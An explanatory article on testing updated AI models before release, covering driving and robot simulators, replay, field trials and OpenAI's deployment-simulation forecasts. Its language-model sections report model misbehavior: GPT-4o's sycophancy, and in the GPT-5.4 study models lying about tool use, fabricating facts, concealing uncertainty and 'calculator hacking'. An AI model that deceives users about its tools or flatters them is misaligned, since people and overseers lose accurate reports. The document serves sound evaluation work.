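# Testing an Updated AI Model Before Release, from Simulator to Controlled Field Trial

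## Why an updated model is tested in two stages

Developers usually test an updated AI model in two stages before releasing it to everyone who depends on it. They first run it in simulation, where its mistakes cannot harm anyone. If the results are good enough, they try it in the real world under tight limits, for example with a small group of users or with a trained operator behind the wheel. Makers of self-driving vehicles, robots, chatbots and medical software all use some form of this procedure, though they divide and name the stages differently.

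The candidate version is the updated model being considered for release. The current version is the model now in use, which developers compare the candidate against. The simulator stage covers all tests in which the candidate acts on recorded or artificial inputs and cannot affect the real world. A field trial is a limited, monitored test of the candidate on real inputs before general release.

Regulators have begun to require similar testing for driverless vehicles. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and keep monitoring their vehicles in service.

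### Why the old version's record does not carry over

A programmer can often tell which functions a change to ordinary software will affect, but not which behaviors will change when a model is retrained. The model's behavior depends on a large set of numerical parameters, and retraining may adjust many of them at once, so a change meant to improve one kind of answer can alter others that nobody was thinking about. A year of good service by the current version is therefore evidence only about that version.

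*RiskBlend* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to run after an update, describes the mechanism in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier learns a boundary between categories, such as fraudulent and honest payments. When developers add new features to the data and retrain, the boundary moves, and a payment that was just on the correct side may now be on the wrong side, although the payment itself has not changed. Developers call such a loss a regression, meaning something the current version did correctly that the candidate does worse.

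Some updates cause more regressions than others. *Alteron* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing successive versions of text classifiers, describes a small pilot that put a model through three updates in a row. Each new version was tested on inputs altered in ways that should not have changed the right answer. The 81 comparisons flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Retraining sometimes raised accuracy on the original texts while making the model less robust to surface changes in them. Quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory, produced only one flag.

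Language models can regress in more mundane ways. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of versions of Anthropic's Claude. Sonnet 4.5 returned premature errors on tasks involving JSON, a standard data format, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, while database and login functions stayed stable. A program that reads the model's output automatically may crash on extra metadata that a human reader would hardly notice.

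Testing each change in an update separately is not enough either. In April 2025, OpenAI combined several training changes into one update of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy, meaning flattery and a readiness to validate users' doubts and anger. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a single overall score can also hide changes in individual cases, since a revision may break some and fix others while the score barely moves. Researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip.

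### What an update has that a first release lacks

The developer of an update is still much better placed than the developer of a new product, mainly because the update can be compared with the current version. The developer can run both versions on the same inputs and check whether the candidate is worse, whereas a first release requires someone to decide in the abstract how good is good enough. A non-inferiority test is a statistical way to check that any decline is within a margin the developer set in advance. The candidate must also meet some absolute standard, because one that slightly improves on a dangerous current version is still dangerous.

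Real use also leaves records of what people ask, which the maker of a first release has to guess. In a replay, developers feed recorded real inputs to the candidate to see what it would have done. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a replay method called deployment simulation, in which a candidate regenerates replies to real past conversations so that OpenAI can forecast its misbehavior rates. However, the records come from people using the old version, and people may use a more capable one differently.

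Known failures are another source of test cases. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers responsible for machine-learning models in live service, and many of them described turning live failures into new test cases. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed weekly, and analysts then collected more data of the same kind for the next round of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) instead proposes a frozen suite, a compact set of core workflows and previously observed failures that runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. A developer can sensibly maintain both a frozen suite, to keep results comparable between versions, and a growing one, to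 keep up with what users are doing now.

A developer can also undo an update that goes wrong after release by returning to the previous version, which is called a rollback. A first release has no previous version, so the developer's only option is to switch the service off.

Some releases fall between the two cases. A robotaxi company entering a new city may have a long driving record elsewhere but none on the local streets. Waymo (2020) described starting in such places with manual driving, then using automated driving with a trained operator aboard, and removing the operator only after a separate decision that the vehicle was ready.

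### Breadth against realism

Simulation is cheap and fast, and a developer can repeat a scenario exactly, which makes it much easier to tell whether a different result comes from the new model or from chance. Simulation also allows tests that nobody could run for real, such as having a child run out in front of a car ten thousand times, at different speeds and in different lighting.

A simulator rests on assumptions about the world, some of which may be wrong. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), on software testing in robotics, lists friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise among the things that make a robot perform differently outside the simulator, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. The gap can have small causes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on assisted and automated driving, warns that minor inaccuracies in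 a simulation's models can propagate and change its results significantly. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) similarly notes that small variations may prevent vehicle controllers trained in simulation from transferring to the real world.

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that, according to self-driving testers at several companies, a simulator adequate for testing how a car plans its route through traffic may be useless for testing how it perceives that traffic. Replay avoids part of the problem because its inputs are real, but a recording cannot react to the model. If the candidate brakes earlier than the current version did, the car behind it in the recording still moves exactly as it did originally. In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings respond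 to what the model does, but the developer has to invent those responses.

A field trial shows how the real world responds to the updated model, but it is slow and expensive, and mistakes affect real people. Developers therefore keep it small, which makes it poor at finding rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a trial of 5,000. A replay of a million recorded conversations should contain about ten instances, provided the recordings include whatever triggers the fault.

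The developer tests in the simulator first to remove candidate models with detectable faults before any customer or pedestrian encounters them. The developer can then use the limited hours of the field trial for questions that are hard to answer well in simulation.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared staged upgrades with immediate replacement on a simulated robot arm that had to grasp, align and place objects. With immediate replacement, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last of six rounds. With staged checks, it stayed at zero. Task success was 67% with the checks and 73% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers think the checks probably reduced task success slightly. Isolated tests missed 40% of the regressions, which appeared only when the candidate ran in parallel with the active version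 on the same stream of inputs. These percentages can't be used to estimate the rates in a real fleet, because more than half the candidates had deliberately planted faults and even the "live" inputs were simulated. The results do support the idea that each stage catches faults the other misses.

### The sequence, step by step

1. The candidate enters the simulator stage together with recorded inputs, artificial scenarios and the collection of past failures. The developer runs it beside the current version. Out of this come scores for both versions and a list of regressions.

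2. The developer compares those results with the pass marks. A candidate that fails goes back for more work, and the repaired model is a new candidate. It should start again from the beginning, because the repair may have broken something else.

3. A candidate that passes enters the field trial. This often begins with shadow running, in which the candidate receives live inputs alongside the current version but its outputs take no effect. An A/B test may follow: it assigns users at random to the current or the candidate version and compares outcomes. For a vehicle, the equivalent is usually driving with a trained operator on board. The trial yields measurements of what happened to real users or on real roads.

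4. The developer makes a second decision on that evidence, which is to approve the candidate, extend the trial or reject it.

5. An approved candidate goes into a phased rollout, a release to a growing share of users or vehicles with a check at each step. Software engineers call the first small slice a canary release. At the end the candidate has become the current version.

6. Monitoring takes in logs, complaints and incident reports from the whole population of users. It produces either an alarm or nothing, and in both cases new material for the next simulator stage.

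7. An alarm that is serious enough leads to a rollback. The old model may not be sufficient by itself. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on the software development life cycle, notes that a model can depend on particular data definitions and search indexes, so the developer has to restore the whole matching set.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through nearly all of this. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, safety tests and hands-on checks by its own experts, and then an A/B test with a small number of users. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear from the company's monitoring. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

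Many organizations divide the two stages further. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed usually had between one and four deployment stages, such as test, staging, canary and shadow. They reviewed the results and approved each promotion by hand, even where retraining was automatic. In defense software, *White paper* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with software-in-the-loop tests of the program alone, then moves through hardware-in-the-loop and system-in-the-loop tests to real-world trials. Carmakers add tests on a closed track, using a real vehicle with real brakes and staging the other road users. The scheme of Qin and colleagues includes a checkpoint before any simulation to check whether the rest of the robot can still call the new version, whether the existing safety rules still cover it, and whether a rollback would still work.

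Suppose a phone company uses a language model to answer customers, and its developers have retrained the model to handle billing questions better. They replay 50,000 old conversations through the candidate, add 300 that had once gone wrong, and have staff pose as abusive customers. The candidate explains bills well but misstates the notice period for business contracts, which the current version gets right, so it fails. A second candidate passes. It runs in shadow on live questions for a week, and the developers find that it is slower at busy hours. They cannot see how customers would react to its answers, because customers are reading the current version's replies. The developers fix the delay and test the candidate in the simulator again. They then give it to 2% of customers in an A/B test, and a slightly smaller share of them ask for a human agent than among customers using the current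 version. The company approves the candidate and releases it to 10% of customers, then to half. That week the marketing department launches a new tariff, which appears in none of the recorded conversations, and the candidate begins to quote the old prices as current. Complaints rise only among the customers it serves. The developers roll back the same afternoon and add the tariff questions to the test set.

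## Simulator tests for vehicles and robots

A simulator test of a self-driving car puts the candidate in a traffic situation and records what it does, including whether it hits anything and how far it gets. Developers can take the situation from a recorded drive, write it themselves, or have a generative model produce it. They also decide how much of the simulated world responds to the candidate, which can reverse the result.

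### Replaying driving logs

A replay uses a driving log, which contains either raw readings from the car's sensors or a processed list of where every nearby car and pedestrian was at each moment. The candidate receives one moment of the log and plans a path for the next few seconds. In open-loop testing, the simplest form of replay, the test software measures how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took, then moves on to the next recorded moment without carrying out the plan.

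Open-loop tests need few resources and give almost the same result every time, but they are unreliable when the candidate would leave the recorded path. Suppose a candidate drifts 10 centimeters toward the curb every half second. The test resets the car to the human's logged path at each step, so the tester sees only a series of 10-centimeter errors, none of them alarming. On a real road the errors would add up, and after ten seconds the car would be two meters off course. The human driver was never in that position, so the log has no data on what the candidate would see there. Open-loop scores also penalize good driving that differs from the human's, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. For example, a candidate loses points if it overtakes a parked van a little earlier than the human did.

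In closed-loop simulation the candidate's plan moves the simulated car, and the next input depends on where the car ended up. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored several planners both ways. A planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, and scored each planner out of 100:

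| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars follow the recording | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based planner | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Extended rule-based planner | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Simple learned planner | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| The recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The learned planner predicted the human driver's path most accurately but drove worst. In one scenario it set off along the human's lane, extrapolated its own small errors and left the road. The simple rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its score in the open-loop test, but it stayed on the road throughout. The learned planner received only the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users. It still outscored more elaborate learned planners in the open-loop test, so a high score on that test does not show that a planner takes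 account of other traffic.

Newer open-loop scores are better at predicting closed-loop results. NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, checks whether a planned four-second path would hit anything, leave the drivable area or make too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems that had also driven Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the systems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between NAVSIM and closed-loop scores was 0.90 across eight systems. The older measure, distance from the human's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop scores across seven systems.

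Even so, NAVSIM ranked some systems wrongly. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM, but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. If a system drives slightly too slowly for four seconds, that barely lowers its NAVSIM score, but doing so over a whole route can make it miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

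These comparisons are between systems with quite different designs, whereas a candidate and the current version are usually similar. *iPad* (2025) is closer to that case because it compares 20 saved training stages of one driving model. Stages with higher overall open-loop scores tended to perform better in closed-loop tests, but stages that avoided collisions better in open-loop replay tended to perform worse. The paper suggests that this is because real road users react and replayed ones do not. A developer who approved an update because it had fewer collisions in replay could therefore be approving a model that drives worse.

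### Traffic that reacts

To avoid this, the simulator needs a model of how other people drive. About ten times a second, the candidate receives the positions of everything around it and plans a path. A controller converts the path into steering and braking, and a vehicle model computes where the car ends up. The traffic model then moves the other vehicles, and the cycle repeats.

The traditional traffic model is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how hard a car accelerates:

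acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s\* a safety margin. The exponent δ sets how sharply acceleration falls near the target speed. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, and the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term reaches 1 and the car begins to brake.

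The formula accounts only for the vehicle directly ahead, so cars that follow it don't make room for others at junctions. The recorded human drive in the table scored 14 points lower when the other cars followed the formula. The drive was a recording, so it could not adjust to the changed traffic.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with a model trained on real traffic. When they tested the same planner in each kind of traffic, the rate of collisions between its car and others was 1.53% with recorded traffic, 2.33% with the formula and 1.45% with the learned model. The learned drivers left the drivable area in 4.8% of cases and the recorded humans did so almost as often, while the formula's drivers never did.

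A traffic model can also favor candidates that resemble it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model had the highest closed-loop scores in a test where the surrounding cars used a similar model, and notes that the similarity may have given it an unfair advantage. A candidate trained and tested among the same simulated drivers could also have an unfair advantage, because it may have learned habits of theirs that real drivers do not share.

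Robot developers depend on closed-loop simulation even more. If a candidate closes a robot's gripper a centimeter further left than the current version did, developers can't tell from a recording whether the cup would have tipped over. A physics simulator has to compute the contact forces and the cup's motion, so the result is subject to the sim-to-real gap.

### Simulating what the operator prevented

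Some of the most useful recordings come from moments when a test operator took control from the driving software. The log shows what the operator did next, but the developer wants to know what the software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo simulates this. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and the software then drives for a few seconds using the recorded sensor data. A program checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.

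If two cars overlap in the simulator, they would not necessarily have crashed on the road, because recorded drivers cannot react. For example, if the software brakes where the operator kept going, the recorded car behind may run into the simulated one. Waymo then replaces the other driver's recorded motion with a model of human collision avoidance, which brakes or swerves after a realistic delay. If the cars still touch, analysts estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

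Waymo counted 18 actual contacts over 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. In its simulations, another 29 contacts would have happened if the operators had not taken over, but more than 99.9% of takeovers did not prevent any contact. The simulated count depends on a model that gives one fixed response to each situation, but a distracted driver might have reacted a second later.

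Waymo can run newer software through the same takeovers, which makes them a convenient test for updates. Schwall and colleagues chose not to do this for their published figures because the newer software had benefited from lessons from those events. Any developer who turns past failures into test cases has this problem, since a candidate that passes may have been tuned to those cases.

### Scenario suites and the attentive driver

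A scenario suite is a collection of test situations that a developer reuses. Each scenario specifies the road, the other road users and what they do. Waymo's suite for collision-avoidance testing covers conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian jumping down from the back of a delivery truck.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the more than 13,000 scenarios that Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo staff had acted out many of them on a closed track while a car recorded the sensor data. Engineers could then change the other vehicles' speeds or positions in simulation to make a collision more likely. They built scenarios entirely in software when staging them would have been too dangerous or the track lacked the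 necessary features, such as light rail. The simulator also imitates the delays of the car's computer, because the candidate would otherwise react unrealistically fast.

Waymo compares the candidate with a simulated human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The simulated driver's reaction time is based on recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road when the danger began, and it is shorter when the danger develops suddenly. Waymo then simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever has the best outcome. This benchmark is stricter than average human driving because real drivers are not always attentive and must choose a response without knowing how it will turn out.

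To pass, the candidate must have no more collisions, and no more events with a serious risk of injury, than the reference model. This standard applies across all scenarios with vehicles, across all those with pedestrians and cyclists, and within each of 35 narrower groups of similar scenarios, so the candidate cannot pass by doing well with cars but poorly with cyclists. The reference model reacts faster in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those harder to pass. Waymo's software met the standard. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists a test of this kind among Waymo's criteria for approving new releases.

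Waymo also uses the suite to check for regressions by comparing each candidate's results with the previous release's. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the candidate had more simulated collisions than its predecessor, which would count as a regression by a simple tally. Engineers found that the candidate braked harder and earlier, whereas the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo judged the new behavior to be more cautious and made no changes, since the candidate still met the standard. That judgment may well have been right, but it came from the company that wanted to release the software.

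A test suite can only cover situations its designers have thought of or seen. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed operator takeovers, found that 106 of them, about a quarter, matched no scenario in the suite, and added them.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate test, which reconstructed conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put either the Waymo software or the attentive-driver model in place of the driver who had to respond. The software avoided a collision in 12 of 16 conflicts and the model in 10. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk and the model 84%. A difference of two crashes is too small to show which is better at avoiding collisions in general. Still, the software did well to match such a demanding benchmark.

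### World models that generate sensor data

The nuPlan simulator gives the planner the exact position of every road user, so it cannot reveal that a candidate model fails to detect a cyclist. Testing the whole system requires sensor data, which developers can produce by reconstructing a recorded street in three dimensions. The reconstructed images degrade when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what was there.

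A learned world model can generate sensor data that recorded drives lack. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can give it driving commands, a layout of the road and its users, or a written description such as snow at dusk. It generates matching camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements) that respond to how the simulated car drives. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo has used it to simulate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

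Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the generated data match real sensor readings, and for an elephant in the road there may be no real recording to compare them with. Waymo does say that long scenes are harder to generate because it is difficult to keep their quality stable. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, write that an inaccurate simulator can cause false alarms, which send engineers after faults that exist only in the simulator, or false confidence, when a real fault does not show up. A world model could cause either. If a generated pedestrian is easier to detect than a real one, the candidate passes a test it should have failed. World models therefore seem most useful for discovering possible failures, which engineers can then try to reproduce by other means.

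### Finding rare crashes and estimating how often they happen

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so developers look for dangerous cases deliberately. One method is evolutionary search, which *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) applies to an emergency-braking test. Each scenario sets the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. The program simulates 20 scattered combinations of these values and measures how dangerous each one is, for example by the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. It favors the most dangerous combinations, mixes their values, changes some slightly at random and simulates the new set. After many rounds, most of the scenarios end in a crash or come close to one.

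Search can reveal that a failure exists but not how often it would happen on the road, because the program deliberately selects scenarios likely to cause failures. Waymo does not use its suite to estimate a crash rate either, because the scenarios are not weighted by how common they are. Kusano and colleagues give another reason for preferring a fixed suite. If a search picks new scenarios for each version, the versions are not compared on the same test.

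Importance sampling estimates a crash rate from tests that simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. To correct for this, the developer gives each run a weight equal to the situation's probability on the road divided by its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

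Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in one of every 1,000 encounters. In 10,000 ordinary simulated encounters there would be about ten late ones. If the candidate hits the pedestrian in 4% of those, the expected number of crashes is 0.4, and the developer will most likely see none. So the developer makes half the runs late ones:

- Late step-outs: 5,000 runs, 200 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
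- Other encounters: 5,000 runs, no crashes. Each has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998.

The raw crash rate is 2%, which is far too high to use as a forecast. The corrected estimate is 200 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 4 crashes per 100,000 encounters. If the current version crashes 150 times in the same runs, its estimate is 3 per 100,000, and the candidate looks worse.

The correction depends on knowing how common late step-outs are. If they occur in one of every 500 encounters, both estimates double, although the candidate still looks worse by the same ratio. The runs that the developer assumed were safe could cause a larger error. A single crash in an ordinary encounter would have added 1.998 to the weighted sum of 0.4 and raised the estimate sixfold. Finding no crashes in 5,000 ordinary runs doesn't rule out a rate of several per 10,000, which would far outweigh the crashes from late step-outs.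 Importance sampling works well when the developer already knows which encounters are dangerous, but it can be badly wrong when the update has made other encounters dangerous.

### Unstable results and cheaper simulators

The same software can get different results in the same scenario, which testers call flakiness. One cause is that the parts of a driving system exchange messages, which may arrive in a different order from run to run. Simulators may also use random numbers to vary the traffic.

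How much scores vary between identical runs depends on the simulator. Wang and colleagues found a variation of about 5 points out of 100 for one model driving in CARLA, the open-source simulator behind Bench2Drive. Many of the published scores they compared came from single runs, so part of SafeDrive's 7-point gap behind the system ranked just above it may be noise. Results varied less on Waymo's platform. When Waymo ran its collision-avoidance test about ten times with identical software, the collision score for a group of scenarios usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group, and the serious-injury score by no more than 0.6%. A developer has to measure this variation before comparing versions, because a candidate that beats the current version by 3 points in a simulator that varies by 5 has not shown any improvement. Running both versions several times on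 each scenario also helps distinguish a real regression from a scenario that sometimes fails with either version.

Repeated runs take time, especially in detailed simulators that model sensors and vehicle physics. Faster simulators skip the sensors and simplify the physics. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds, using two open-source driving systems. The pass or fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other. Most of the matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. When the results differed, the scenario had usually failed only in the detailed simulator.

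SimFusion uses paired runs from a faster simulator and a more detailed one to train a small model that predicts whether the two will agree on a new scenario. If agreement is likely, SimFusion runs the scenario in the faster simulator. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. In three hours of searching on the emergency-braking test, SimFusion found an average of 247 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, compared with 76 for the detailed simulator alone and 17 for the faster one alone. Across all the tests, SimFusion found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs.

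The researchers then took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the emergency-braking test, 20% of the sample failed. Missing such failures is acceptable in a search for faults, where every extra fault found is useful, but not in a test that decides whether to release an update. A developer could use the mixed method to find difficult scenarios, then run both the candidate and the current version through all of them in the detailed simulator.

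## Simulator tests for language models

A chatbot's environment is mostly text, so its simulator can be much simpler than a car's. The tester gives the candidate a message, known as a prompt, and examines the reply. The source of the prompt largely determines what the tester can conclude from the result.

### Fixed test sets and adversarial prompts

Most developers keep fixed sets of prompts and test every new version on them. Some sets measure ability, for example with exam questions or programming tasks. Others contain adversarial prompts, which people or other models wrote to provoke a particular fault. OpenAI also has a set it calls "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved.

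These tests show how a candidate handles situations that someone has already seen or imagined, including some that might not come up in ordinary use for months. They give little indication of how often a fault will occur in use, because the testers chose the prompts for their difficulty.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares how often OpenAI's models failed on challenging prompts and in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment but produced harassing content in 63 of every 100,000 replies to real users, a rate about 330 times lower. The rate in real use was about 1,200 times lower than on the prompts for graphic violence and about 60 times lower for sexual content, so no single factor would convert one rate into the other. The extremism prompts were no help in predicting real use,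 because four successive versions failed on 0.0% of them while the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

Some test sets are designed to cover a body of rules. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, used language models to write 1,800 test scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios generated from a structured description of the regulations covered 48% of the requirements, compared with 33% for scenarios built around invented types of customer. The structured description had no clear advantage over simply asking a model for scenarios. A bank can use these coverage figures to check whether its sanctions screening has been tested at all, but not to estimate how many customers a fault would affect.

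### Deployment simulation in five steps

OpenAI's deployment simulation draws its prompts at random from real conversations, so common requests appear often and rare ones rarely. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current version. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it.

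2. The candidate writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the live service as closely as possible.

3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.

4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for grading each one. A grader, which is itself a language model, then labels the replies. The share with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.

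5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new version. This shows whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The researchers write X → Y for a run in which model X continues conversations that people had with model Y. In GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2, for example, GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in GPT-5.2's conversations. The rate of a fault in the run X → Y, written r(X → Y), is the forecast of r(X), the fault's rate once X is in use.

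Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, read its answer and then asked which contract was cheaper over two years. The simulation keeps the conversation up to that second question and has GPT-5.4 answer it instead of GPT-5.2. The test ends there, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new answer. Like an open-loop test of a car, the method checks only one step at a time. It could miss a candidate model that gradually talks a user into something over ten replies. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, and it requires simulated users, who differ from real people.

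### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four ChatGPT Thinking models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the rates describe ordinary consumer chats.

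They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulator more realistic and, on April 20, registered the new forecasts that they later scored. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

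The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the harmful-content categories that also had challenging prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive versions in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' misses were on extremism, where their score stayed at zero and so could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7, a much smaller lead. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

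The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This correlation is less informative than it looks because some faults are hundreds of times more common than others, and common faults tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

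The main registered test asked whether the simulation could beat that simple forecast. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies sampled and K the number that had the fault. A lower loss is better. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation had a lower loss than assuming that nothing would change, but its average loss was no lower. The p-value was 0.66, above the usual 0.05 threshold for claiming a difference, so the study provides no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall.

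The April 20 figures looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20), partly because of a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts. The simulation had a lower average loss than estimates from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected that comparison after seeing the outcomes and do not treat the result as confirmation.

A few categories account for most of the overall result. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

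| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools very accurately. The rate tripled, and a developer who relied on the old rate would have had no warning. The simulation also predicted a rise in concealed uncertainty that did not happen, and it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

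The simulator's worst failure involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This fault first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misbehavior that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. In a retrospective test, the automated audit detected it in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast rate was 21 times too low. It suggested that the update had nearly eliminated the fault, when the rate had tripled.

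The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is of limited use to a developer, who can't know before the release which categories will change by that much. On this record, a developer has good reason to investigate when the simulation forecasts a large increase, but little reason to stop checking a category because it forecasts an improvement.

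### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live service, or because people talk to the new version about different things. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations (GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4). This run uses the same model and conversations as real use, so any difference from the real rates comes from the environment. Any difference between this run and the run of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations (GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) comes from the conversations, since nothing else changed.

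The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. In some categories the two kinds of error partly canceled each other out, so a forecast could be accurate by luck.

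Before a release, a developer can check the simulator by running the current version on its own recent conversations, because that version's real fault rates are already known. If the simulated rate for a fault is wrong by a factor of ten, the candidate's simulated rate for the same fault deserves little trust.

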